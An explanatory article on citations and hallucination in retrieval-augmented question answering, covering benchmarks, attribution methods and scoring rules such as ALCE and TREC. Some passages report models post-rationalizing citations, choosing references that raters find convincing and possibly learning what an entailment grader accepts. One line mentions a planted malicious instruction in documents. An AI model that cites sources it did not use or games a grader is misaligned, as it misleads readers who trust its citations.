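# Source Attribution and Hallucination in Question Answering over Retrieved Documents

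## Retrieved documents, citations and what counts as support

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which uses it to answer a question. A language model on its own can draw only on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at some date, leaves out private files and includes no record of its sources. Retrieved documents can be newer, can come from a company's own archive, and give the reader something to check the answer against. The name RAG dates from 2020. By 2023, commercial services such as Bing Chat and Perplexity were answering questions from web pages and linking to them.

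Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, point out that a plain RAG system needs an added mechanism to refer readers to its documents. They also found that the field is young (28 papers in 2023, 96 in 2024) and its vocabulary unsettled. Three quarters of the papers write of "citing" evidence, 62 percent of "attributing" text to it and 13 percent of "quoting" it, and many use more than one of these terms. Below, "citation" means a marker that links a claim or a sentence to a document or passage.

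### One question from search to citation

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark for systems that cite sources. One of its questions is "When did US break away from England?"

Gao and colleagues search a snapshot of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, split into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's, and returns the top hundred. The language model receives only the first few of these. The main model in the experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 (a March 2023 version of ChatGPT), could fit five passages in its prompt.

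A program then assembles the prompt, which contains an instruction to write an accurate, engaging and concise answer with citations, two worked examples, the retrieved passages and the question, in that order. Each passage has a number and a title ("American Decolonization", "Decolonization", "American Revolution"). The model continues the text with a sentence about the first step toward independence, followed by the numbers 1 and 2 in square brackets, and a sentence about the Treaty of Paris, followed by a bracketed 3.

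The model generates those numerals the same way it generates words, by predicting what comes next, and nothing in this set-up prevents it from writing a 2 instead of the 3. Other systems add the markers in a separate step. The search can also miss answers. For the set of ambiguous factual questions that includes this one, the top five passages covered only 56.8 percent of the answers that the benchmark checks for. When the passages lack an answer, the model can leave it out or supply it from parametric knowledge, and in either case it can write a bracketed number after the sentence.

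Short passages are easier for a person to verify, which is partly why Gao and colleagues settled on citing passages of 100 words. Bing Chat at the time cited entire web pages. Coarse citations are still the norm in research. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43 percent of studies cite whole documents, 40 percent cite paragraphs and 12 percent cite single sentences.

### Claims, support and truth

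A claim is a single checkable statement, and one sentence may hold several. "The US declared independence in 1776 and signed the Treaty of Paris in 1783" holds two. A source supports a claim if the source, read on its own terms, establishes it. Support can be full, partial or absent, and a passage that covers only the treaty partially supports the example sentence. Groundedness is the degree to which the supplied documents support the claims in an answer, whether or not the answer cites them. Citation correctness is narrower and depends on whether the cited document supports the claim it is cited for. If the example sentence cited a different document for each claim, and each document supported only that claim, swapping the citation markers would make both citations wrong but leave the sentence just as grounded.

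None of these terms depends on whether an answer is true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied to the model gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. That answer is true, but the document contradicts it. If the model had answered 2001, its answer would have been false but fully supported, and a citation to the document would have been correct.

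An answer can be false even when an accurate source appears to support it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a quotation. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, they judged 59.3 percent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported by the quotation. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, they rated only 22.2 percent both true and informative.

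Part of that gap comes from lenient reading. The Red Bull page shows that the company has a slogan, but it is not evidence about whether the drink makes wings grow. Menick and colleagues note that the format also contributes. If the search finds no page denying that the drink makes wings grow, a truthful answer has nothing to quote. For the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, there are articles debunking it, and GopherCite answered correctly.

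### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers use the word hallucination both for unsupported answers and for false ones. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's history. In machine translation, it first meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the input did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a document, the word increasingly came to mean factual error. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) already uses this later sense, describing hallucinations as false statements that look plausible at a glance.

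An answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization may well call that a hallucination because it departs from the source, while someone who works on open-ended factual questions may not, because it is true.

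The older sense is more useful for RAG because an evaluator already has the documents, while checking whether a claim is true takes further investigation. From here on, hallucination therefore means a claim that the supplied documents do not support. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark covering nine tasks, follows the same rule wherever a task comes with a text, counting a fact that the text does not entail as a hallucination even if it is correct.

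Other works define hallucination differently. Under a common older division, an "extrinsic" hallucination is a statement that readers cannot verify from the source. *HalluLens* (2025) keeps the term but applies it to text that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Two benchmarks can therefore both report a hallucination rate but count different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that differences between benchmark results may partly reflect these differences in definition.

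Definitions of hallucination differ on claims that nobody can verify. Liu and colleagues choose a reference (a body of facts, plus a rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict) and count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to that reference. In their RAG example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, supposedly on the east coast above New York. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model nevertheless answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people. Liu and colleagues label the capital and its location false and the population "unknown", so only the first two count as hallucinations under their definition. Under the definition used here, all three count because the document supports none of them.

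### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) introduced a test of support for human evaluators, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The evaluator writes "According to", then the passage offered as support for a claim, then the claim itself. The claim passes if an ordinary listener would affirm the resulting sentence.

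Their running example is a Wikipedia paragraph on George Harrison, which says that he was born on 25 February 1943 and that his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album appeared counts as supported, although the paragraph doesn't mention his age, because the listener can do the subtraction. Support thus allows some inference, and how much is partly a matter of judgment. For example, if a text lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, the total is 558 minutes. But to conclude that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts that long, the listener must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions.

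A claim must be understandable on its own before an evaluator can check whether a source supports it. Rashkin and colleagues require a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing nothing except the time of speaking. If a system says "he was 25 years old" in a conversation, nobody can affirm or deny "According to Wikipedia, he was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is still incomplete because it doesn't specify the time it refers to. When the system's sentence falls short, the evaluator uses the preceding conversation to expand it into a full sentence with the same meaning, which linguists call an explicature. This isn't always possible. If the system answers the question about Harrison's age with "the band was The Beatles", it is unclear which band is meant, so the evaluator doesn't go on to check for support.

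The annotators work in two steps. They first see the output and the conversation without the source, and say whether they can interpret all of the information in the output. They see the source only if they can, and then judge whether it fully supports all of that information. Hiding the source at first proved crucial, because people otherwise tend to use it to make sense of vague sentences. In the second step, annotators answer "no" if the wording is misleading or even one detail is slightly altered.

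The test deliberately ignores whether a statement is true. "According to this page, Google was founded in 2001" passes if the page gives that date, and whether the page is reliable is a separate question.

Citations in the middle of a sentence make the standalone requirement harder to meet. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give an answer about the world's biggest penguin in which one citation marker directly follows the word "tallest". That word alone is not a claim, so the cited document must support the full statement that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, not merely contain the word "tallest".

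### Correct citations and faithful citations

A correct citation can still misrepresent where an answer came from. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and two retrieved documents. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and Document 2 praises the city's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation.

Suppose the model takes the answer "Berlin" from document 1 and cites that document. The citation is correct because document 1 supports the claim, and faithful because the model relied on document 1 to produce it. If the model instead produces "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and attaches document 1 afterwards because it fits, the citation is still correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. If the model attaches document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is incorrect,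 and a reader can see this by opening the document.

Readers cannot tell the faithful citation to document 1 from the post-rationalized one, because the text of the two answers is identical. Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions: the document is among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. Comparing texts can settle the first two conditions, but testing the third requires an experiment, such as changing the document and observing whether the answer changes.

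When a model correctly names the capital of Germany and cites a good source, it hardly matters whether the model worked from that source. Wallat and colleagues argue that it matters more in law or medicine, where the documents are complex and hard to check. Readers there may take a citation as a sign that the model worked from the document, and that trust is misplaced if it did not.

### From quoted web pages to attributed question answering

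The first of these systems cited sources largely to help paid evaluators. For WebGPT, in 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search Bing, follow links and quote extracts in a text-only browser. The extracts became numbered references for its answer, so labelers could check the answer against them instead of researching the subject themselves. GopherCite followed in March 2022, using a 280-billion-parameter model whose output was constrained so that every quotation was verbatim. Menick and colleagues reported that raters found 80 percent of its answers to a filtered set of factual questions plausible and supported, but noted that their method did not guarantee that the answer was based on the quotation. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, found the 80 percent hard to interpret, because the evaluation had dropped 192 of its 307 questions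 after raters skipped some items. In their simplified version of the task, a system receives a question and returns a short answer with a pointer to one passage in a fixed collection. The score is the share of questions for which most raters, following the AIS guidelines, find that the passage supports the answer, so raters don't have to judge whether the answer is true. The models in all three studies are now obsolete, but the task still takes this form.

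Unlike raters, whose job is to open the sources, most readers seem not to open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in March 2024 with 303 paid participants and the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, since superseded. Participants asked whatever they liked and rated their trust in each answer, which came with no links, with links that a Google search had found for it, or with random links from other people's questions. Even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one link, just under 10 percent. They had nothing at stake, and people with a medical or legal problem may well check more. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but the experiment does not show whether checking lowered trust or doubt prompted the checking.

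In 2021, Nakano and colleagues wrote that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on them too much. They also saw that training on human ratings rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, whether or not these reflect the evidence as a whole. Opening the link does not solve this problem. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a scientific study. A reader who follows the citation will find that the study supports the claim, but will not learn that several later studies failed to replicate the result.

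## How systems attach citations to answers

Some questions require more than one document to answer. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. In the web search results, document 2 states that Kinshasa is the capital, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both to check the answer "28 March 2004". Systems attach citations in four main ways, and could cite different documents for this question depending on which they use.

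### Writing the markers with the answer

In the simplest method, the model writes the citation markers itself while it answers from the numbered documents, as in the ALCE example. This takes one model call and a few extra tokens (words or parts of words).

For the coup, the model might write the date and cite documents 2 and 4, which together fully support the answer. It might instead cite only document 4, or documents 3 and 4. A reader who opens document 4 would then find a coup in Kinshasa, but would have to already know, or look up, that Kinshasa is the capital.

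Models differ widely in how well they cite. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave two models from 2023 the same prompt, with five passages per question and two worked examples. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the cited passages supported 75 percent of the sentences written by GPT-3.5-turbo and 14 percent of those written by Llama-2-7B, which rarely included citations.

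### Finding sources after the answer

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) starts from a finished text, which any language model may have written with or without documents, and looks for sources afterwards. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, first writes questions that together cover everything in the text that needs checking. Google Search returns five web pages for each question, a program cuts the pages into overlapping stretches of four sentences, and a smaller model picks the stretch most relevant to the question. PaLM then states which answer the text implies and which answer the evidence implies. If the two differ, it changes the text as little as possible to match the evidence. The output is the revised text and a list of up to five pieces of evidence.

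Suppose a model without any documents answers that the coup took place in 1960. If RARR's search found the report in document 4, it would change the date to 28 March 2004 and cite the report as evidence. If the search instead found a page about a coup in 1960, RARR would keep the answer and cite that page. Wallat and colleagues class citations of this kind as unfaithful by design, because the source had no part in producing the answer. This reasoning applies only to claims RARR leaves unchanged, since it takes the wording of its edits from the evidence.

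The phrasing of a search also affects which sources it finds. One text in the tests stated that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article repeating the claim, while a search for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

Human raters judged whether the evidence fully supported each sentence, before and after RARR edited the text. The share of supported sentences rose from 35.4 to 43.4 percent for PaLM's answers to factual questions, from 24.5 to 31.5 percent for its step-by-step reasoning, and from 13.2 to 28.3 percent for replies by LaMDA, a Google dialog model. Most sentences remained unsupported, partly because RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. EFEC, an earlier editing system, reached 48.3 percent on the factual questions, but often by cutting the text down to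 one sentence. Raters found that EFEC preserved the intent of the original in 16 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for RARR.

Irrelevant evidence can lead RARR to make a correct text wrong. PaLM had written, correctly, that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, which shows reruns, and replaced NBC with MeTV. An edit can also leave a text contradicting itself. RARR corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. The method also takes many calls to a large model for each text. It nevertheless remained a standard baseline for newer methods, including in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025).

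### Choosing passages before the answer

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that selects the passages to cite before writing the answer, rather than after. Given the question and the documents, the model first copies, word for word, the passages that help answer the question. A program locates each copied passage in the documents and discards any it cannot find. The model then sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and writes the sentences in order, each from its own group, which becomes the sentence's citation.

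For the coup, the model would have to select both the statement about the capital and the report of the coup, then group them. The finished sentence would cite the exact words of both. If the model missed the statement about the capital in the first step, it could still write the right date, but the citation would leave out that statement.

A model that chooses passages before writing still picks up details from nearby text, because it sees the surrounding documents with the chosen passages highlighted. Of the 109 sentences that raters judged not fully supported, about 42 percent were partially supported, and the details missing from the highlighted passage often appeared in the same sentence as that passage or in the one next to it.

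Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method with ALCE-style prompting, using Google's first Gemini model (2023) for both. In the version they gave to raters, the model selects passages, then plans and writes in a single call. On questions that call for a long answer, raters found 94.4 percent of the method's sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6 percent for ALCE-style prompting, and took 35 seconds instead of 59 to check an answer. Checking was faster because the cited text averaged 48 tokens per sentence, while ALCE-style citations to whole documents averaged 2,153. But on summaries of several documents, the method had fewer fully supported sentences than ALCE-style prompting, at 79.9 percent compared with 89.3 percent. Whole documents have an advantage in this comparison because they contain more text that could support a sentence.

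The extra steps make the method slower and more computationally intensive than writing the answer directly, and a mistake in selection can carry through to the final answer.

### Computing sources from the model's behavior

The remaining approach doesn't ask the model for citations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, take a finished answer and measure which parts of the documents it depends on. A program splits the documents into sentences, removes a random selection of them, and has the model compute how probable the original answer would be given only the rest. It repeats this at least 32 times with different selections and fits a linear formula to the results:

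$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed in and 0 if the program removed it, $p(v)$ is the probability of the original answer given the remaining sentences, and $b$ is a constant. The output is the set of weights $w_i$. The larger $w_i$ is, the less likely the answer becomes without sentence $i$. The fitting procedure sets many weights to zero, on the assumption that an answer depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences in one example about the weather in Antarctica.

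In the coup example, removing the report from document 4 should make "28 March 2004" far less probable. Removing the statement about Kinshasa may change almost nothing if the model can supply the capital from parametric knowledge. ContextCite would then give document 4 a high score and document 2 a score near zero, although a reader needs document 2 to check the answer. If the model misread document 4 and gave a wrong date, ContextCite would still point to document 4, which would help someone trace the mistake but would be a poor citation. When Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues planted a malicious instruction in the documents, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

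In the ContextCite paper's tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini (both from 2024), the sentences that ContextCite scored highest mattered at least as much to the answer as those that simpler methods picked. ContextCite needs 32 or more extra passes through the model for each answer.

Reading the model's attention weights takes less computation. When a language model produces a token, components called attention heads assign a weight to each earlier token, which determines how much information they take from it. A system can average these weights over all heads and cite the passage with the highest total. This method performed almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, since many heads attend to text unrelated to the answer.

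Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how much to rely on each head. For each of 2,000 training examples, their method, AT2, removes random parts of the context 32 times. It then adjusts one coefficient per head until the weighted attention predicts the effect of the removals. This training takes about 64,000 passes through the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini the scores were about as accurate as those from many removals per answer. Because AT2 learns to predict the effect of removal, it too could give document 2 a low score. Both methods also need access to the model's probabilities or internal values, which users of a commercial service often lack.

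### Training models to cite

Llama-2-7B performed poorly, so Huang, Hu and colleagues trained it. They first fine-tuned it on answers that ChatGPT had written with citations, then trained it with rewards. The model gained 0.2 points for each expected piece of information in its answer, each sentence that its cited passages supported, and each citation that helped support its sentence, and it lost 0.2 points for each failure. To check support, they used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another.

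The rewards guide training in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model writes several drafts sentence by sentence, a program keeps those with the highest rewards after each sentence, and the model then trains on the best complete draft. In reinforcement learning, the program attaches each reward to the place that earned it, such as the closing bracket of a citation or the last token of a sentence. Combining the two methods worked best.

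On ASQA, the share of sentences supported by their citations (citation recall) rose from 14.1 percent in the untrained model to 74.8 percent after it was trained to imitate ChatGPT, then to 77.8 percent after training with rewards. Imitation accounted for nearly all of this gain. The rewards helped more on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions, where recall rose from 49.7 to 60.9 percent and the share of useful citations (citation precision) rose from 45.7 to 60.2 percent. On QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, both figures stayed near 20 percent. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training, the model's recall rose from 51.3 to 66.1 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for ChatGPT.

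In versions of the model trained separately on each set of questions, leaving out the citation rewards made answers longer and cut citation recall on ASQA from 77.7 to 49.5 percent. Leaving out the content reward improved citations on ASQA and ELI5, but the model found fewer of the correct answers on QAMPARI.

The same method awarded the points in training and scored the results, so the gains may partly reflect the model learning what the entailment model accepts. Huang, Hu and colleagues inspected 30 answers by hand. Of the citation errors they found, 63 percent involved a misread passage, 32 percent an unnecessary citation and 5 percent a mixed-up passage number. The percentages imply only about 19 errors, but they suggest that misreading passages was a bigger problem than mixing up their numbers.

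Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving*, train a model to cite sources without imitating a stronger model. In their method, START, the model answers a question from parametric knowledge, splits the answer into claims, sorts the claims randomly into groups and writes an invented document around each group. Since each document is written from specific claims, the correct citation for every claim is known. After training on these examples, the model writes several answers per question, trains on the best, and then learns from pairs in which one answer is better supported or more complete than the other. It goes through this cycle three times.

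The invented documents alone did not teach START to cite. After the first stage, its F1 on ASQA, which combines citation recall and precision, was 23.5, lower than the 38.9 of Llama-2-13B with ordinary prompting. The three cycles raised it to 72.0, 78.5 and 80.0. F1 also rose from 10.0 to 65.6 on ELI5 and from 9.5 to 58.2 on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. But the answers to ELI5 became less complete, as the share of expected claims they covered fell from 11.9 to 9.6 percent. Here, too, the same entailment model supplied both the training rewards and the evaluation scores.

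Both studies trained versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model that is now obsolete. Neither study's rewards measure whether the model relied on the passage it cites. According to Buchmann and Gurevych, fine-tuning was still the usual way to improve generated citations in 2025, but it requires elaborate data collection and can make a model lose other abilities.

### What commercial interfaces return

Companies that sell access to their models return citations as data, which developers can turn into links or footnotes. The companies differ in how precisely their citations identify the source.

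Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes a system that cites single sentences or runs of consecutive sentences. The system splits a document into sentences before the model reads it. The model writes its citations in a fixed internal format, and a program converts them into the quoted text and its location. The location is a range of characters in a plain text file, a range of pages in a PDF, or a range of blocks in a document the developer has divided by hand. For a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the citation for the answer "green" gives the first sentence and the character positions 0 to 20.

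This is the first of the four methods, with a program, rather than the model, supplying the quotation. Enabling it slightly increases the input that customers pay for, but the quoted text does not count as output. Claude cannot cite scanned pages without extractable text. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may yield few or no citations. It advises developers who extract particular facts to check that each one has a citation, because the interface does not guarantee it.

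OpenAI's *File search* covers answers from files that a developer has uploaded, where each citation identifies the whole file. OpenAI's developer reference lists the file's ID, its name and the citation's position in the answer. In OpenAI's sample response, two identical citations to the same PDF appear at position 992, and neither shows which part of the PDF it refers to. Developers can request the retrieved passages, but the interface omits them by default. If the statement about Kinshasa and the report of the coup were in one uploaded file, the reader would see the same file name twice. For web pages, OpenAI gives the start and end of the citation in the answer.

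Google Cloud's *Annotation* likewise marks the part of the answer attributed to a source, which may be a web page, a file or a place. AWS's *CitationLocation*, in Amazon Bedrock, can identify the cited material by its characters, document chunk, page, search result or web address. A product built on any of these interfaces can show less than the interface returns, so a reader who sees only a document's name cannot tell whether the system recorded a more exact location.

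### Right answers with incomplete citations

If a model answers the question about the coup with "1960", no combination of the retrieved documents supports the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych call this response failure. If the model gives the right date but cites only document 4, the evidence is incomplete, which they call citation failure. Earlier studies of model-written citations counted the two together, so a low citation score could result from a bad answer alone.

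To separate citation failures from wrong answers, Buchmann and Gurevych built CiteControl, a benchmark drawn from four sets of questions with known answers and evidence documents. Each question comes with about 20 documents, including distractors. The researchers first check whether the model's answer is correct. If it is, they calculate what share of the evidence documents the model cited, counting only its first few citations so that it cannot score well by citing everything. This requires no entailment model or LLM judge.

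Each question in two of the sets requires only one document. In RepliQA, the document contains the answer word for word, and in BoolQ-M, the answer is "yes" or "no". MuSiQue questions require chains of two to four facts, like the question about the coup. NeoQA is based on invented news articles and has two-step questions and questions about the time between two events.

The tests covered 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. With a single document, models of three billion parameters or more cited the right one over 95 percent of the time when they answered correctly. Questions that need several documents were harder for all of them:

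| Model | MuSiQue: correct answers (%) | MuSiQue: evidence cited (%) | NeoQA: correct answers (%) | NeoQA: evidence cited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 64.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 91.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.4 | 76.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.6 | 49.1 | 52.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.5 | 14.1 | 19.1 | 8.6 |

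The columns for evidence cited cover only questions the model answered correctly. With wrong answers included, Qwen3-32B's figure on MuSiQue would be 62.5 percent instead of 76.1, and GPT-5.2's would be 80.2 instead of 87.0. Response failure, where the answer itself is wrong, therefore explains part of the low scores in such tests, but a good deal of citation failure remains even when the answer is correct.

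Models most often cited the document that contains the answer and missed those earlier in the chain. In the example, they would cite the report of the coup and omit the statement about the capital. This isn't only because the earlier documents lack the words of the answer, since most models cited almost perfectly on BoolQ-M, where no document contains the answer "yes" or "no". On NeoQA, most models also cited better for time spans, which they had to calculate from two articles, than for two-step questions. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a document containing the exact answer leads models to cite it instead of the others.

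On both of the harder sets, most models cited too few documents, and some of their citations were wrong. On MuSiQue, models neglected the documents less when they had already seen the facts in training. On the two single-document sets, the effect of having seen the facts varied from model to model.

CiteControl sets a strict standard because it requires a citation even for facts that the model could supply from parametric knowledge. A reader who already knows that Kinshasa is the capital doesn't need the citation to document 2. The answers are also only a few words long, so the percentages may not apply to long reports with dozens of claims.

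A small search model called Dragon, given the question and the correct answer, found 70.4 percent of the evidence on MuSiQue. Only five of the 18 language models did better, even when counting only the questions they answered correctly. Dragon was relatively good at finding the early documents in a chain, because it could match them to the question. Attention-based scores helped most with the document containing the answer.

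Buchmann and Gurevych therefore added up three scores for each document: the probability with which the model wrote its citation, the attention it received and its match with the search. They tested this on six Llama and Qwen models, using the four sets and two more with longer answers. Averaged over all the sets, the combined score improved on each model's own citations by at least 5 percent in relative terms, without retraining or generating more text.

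## How citation quality is scored

Buchmann and Gurevych could check citations against a known list of evidence documents. Most questions come without such a list, so a person, an entailment model or an LLM judge has to read the cited passages and decide whether they support the sentence that cites them. The usual scores are again citation recall, the share of sentences that are supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that are useful.

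These descriptions leave open, for example, how to score a sentence that two passages support only when read together, or one that a single passage only half supports. Benchmarks treat such cases differently, so the same answer can get very different scores.

### Recall and precision in ALCE

For the ALCE benchmark, Gao and colleagues score an answer sentence by sentence. If the answer is a list, each item counts as a sentence. Let $s_i$ be one of the $n$ sentences and $C_i$ the passages it cites. The function $\phi(p, s)$ is 1 if the text $p$ entails the sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise. To test a sentence, a program joins all its cited passages into one text:

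$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad r_i = 1 \text{ if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A sentence without citations gets 0, and so does a sentence whose passages support all but one detail.

Precision looks at citations one at a time. A citation $c$ is superfluous if it does not support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence without it:

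$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

A citation is precise if its sentence passes the recall test and the citation is not superfluous. Citation precision is the fraction of all citations in the answer that are precise.

If two passages each fully support a sentence, both citations are precise. Gao and colleagues wanted this because writers often cite more than one source for an important claim, and readers may welcome that for medical advice. But the rule can penalize a reasonable citation that supports only part of a sentence. In an example from *ALiiCE* (2024), one cited passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its two claims, so ALCE counts the second citation as superfluous. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment model cannot recognize partial support and that this lowers precision compared with human ratings.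 Their human raters accepted a citation that partially supported the sentence, as long as the citations together supported it fully.

Researchers often combine the two scores into citation F1, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) defines as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

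F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is closer to the lower of the two scores. A system with 90 percent recall and 30 percent precision gets an F1 of 45 percent, although the ordinary average is 60 percent.

### Weighted scores at TREC

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a yearly evaluation backed by the US standards agency NIST. Research teams run their systems on the same questions, and assessors grade the output. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how TREC scored the citations in 45 submissions, using answers to 36 questions. Unlike ALCE, the track gave credit for partial support. A passage got a weight of 1 if it fully supported the sentence citing it, 0.5 if it supported part of the sentence and 0 if it supported none.

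Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and the organizers could not afford to have people read them all. They chose to cover more questions and had assessors read only the first citation of each sentence. If $w_i$ is the weight of that citation (0 for a sentence without one), $n$ the number of sentences and $m$ the number of sentences with at least one citation, then:

$$\text{weighted precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

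Weighted precision and recall are equal when every sentence has a citation, and recall falls further below precision as the share of uncited sentences grows. One submission built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now obsolete, had a weighted precision of 0.698 but a recall of 0.445, which implies that about a third of its sentences had no citation. Another, built on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.646 on both, so it ranks below the first on precision but above it on recall.

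Because only the first citation is graded, precision cannot penalize answers with too many citations, although Thakur and colleagues write that it does. A system could follow one good citation with 19 irrelevant ones without lowering its score, while a system that put an irrelevant passage first would lose the whole point. The organizers kept both formulas and the restriction to the first citation the following year, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*.

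### One answer under three rules

Suppose a system answers a question about a bridge with four sentences:

| Sentence | Cited passages | What the passages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 1 and 2 | Passage 1 gives the date. Passage 2 is about another bridge. |
| It is 500 meters long and carries eight lanes. | 3 and 4 | Passage 3 gives only the length, passage 4 only the lanes. |
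| A London firm designed it for £90,000. | 5 | Passage 5 names the firm but gives no fee. |
| Visitors can climb its arch. | none | |

Under ALCE, the first two sentences pass the recall test, because passage 1 entails the date and passages 3 and 4 together entail the length and the lanes. The sentence about the firm fails because passage 5 does not entail the fee, and the sentence about visitors fails because it has no citation. Recall is therefore 2/4. Of the five citations, the one to passage 2 is unnecessary, and the one to passage 5 does not count because its sentence failed the recall test. The citations to passages 3 and 4 both count, because neither passage is enough without the other. Precision is therefore 3/5.

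At TREC 2024, an assessor would read only passages 1, 3 and 5. Passage 1 earns 1 point and the other two earn 0.5 each, for a total of 2. Recall is 2/4, because the answer has four sentences, and precision is 2/3, because three of them have citations. The recall matches ALCE's by coincidence. TREC gives half a point less than ALCE to the sentence about length and lanes, which its two passages together fully support, and half a point more to the sentence with the unsupported fee.

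*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule, used in another TREC track, that every document cited for a sentence must fully support it on its own. None of the sentences about the bridge meets this rule. Even the one giving the opening date fails, because passage 1 states the date outright but passage 2, which is also cited, does not fully support the sentence.

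| Rule | Opening date | Length and lanes | Firm and fee | Visitors | Recall, or share of supported sentences | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 | 3/5 |
| TREC 2024 RAG | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| RAGTIME | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/4 | not defined |

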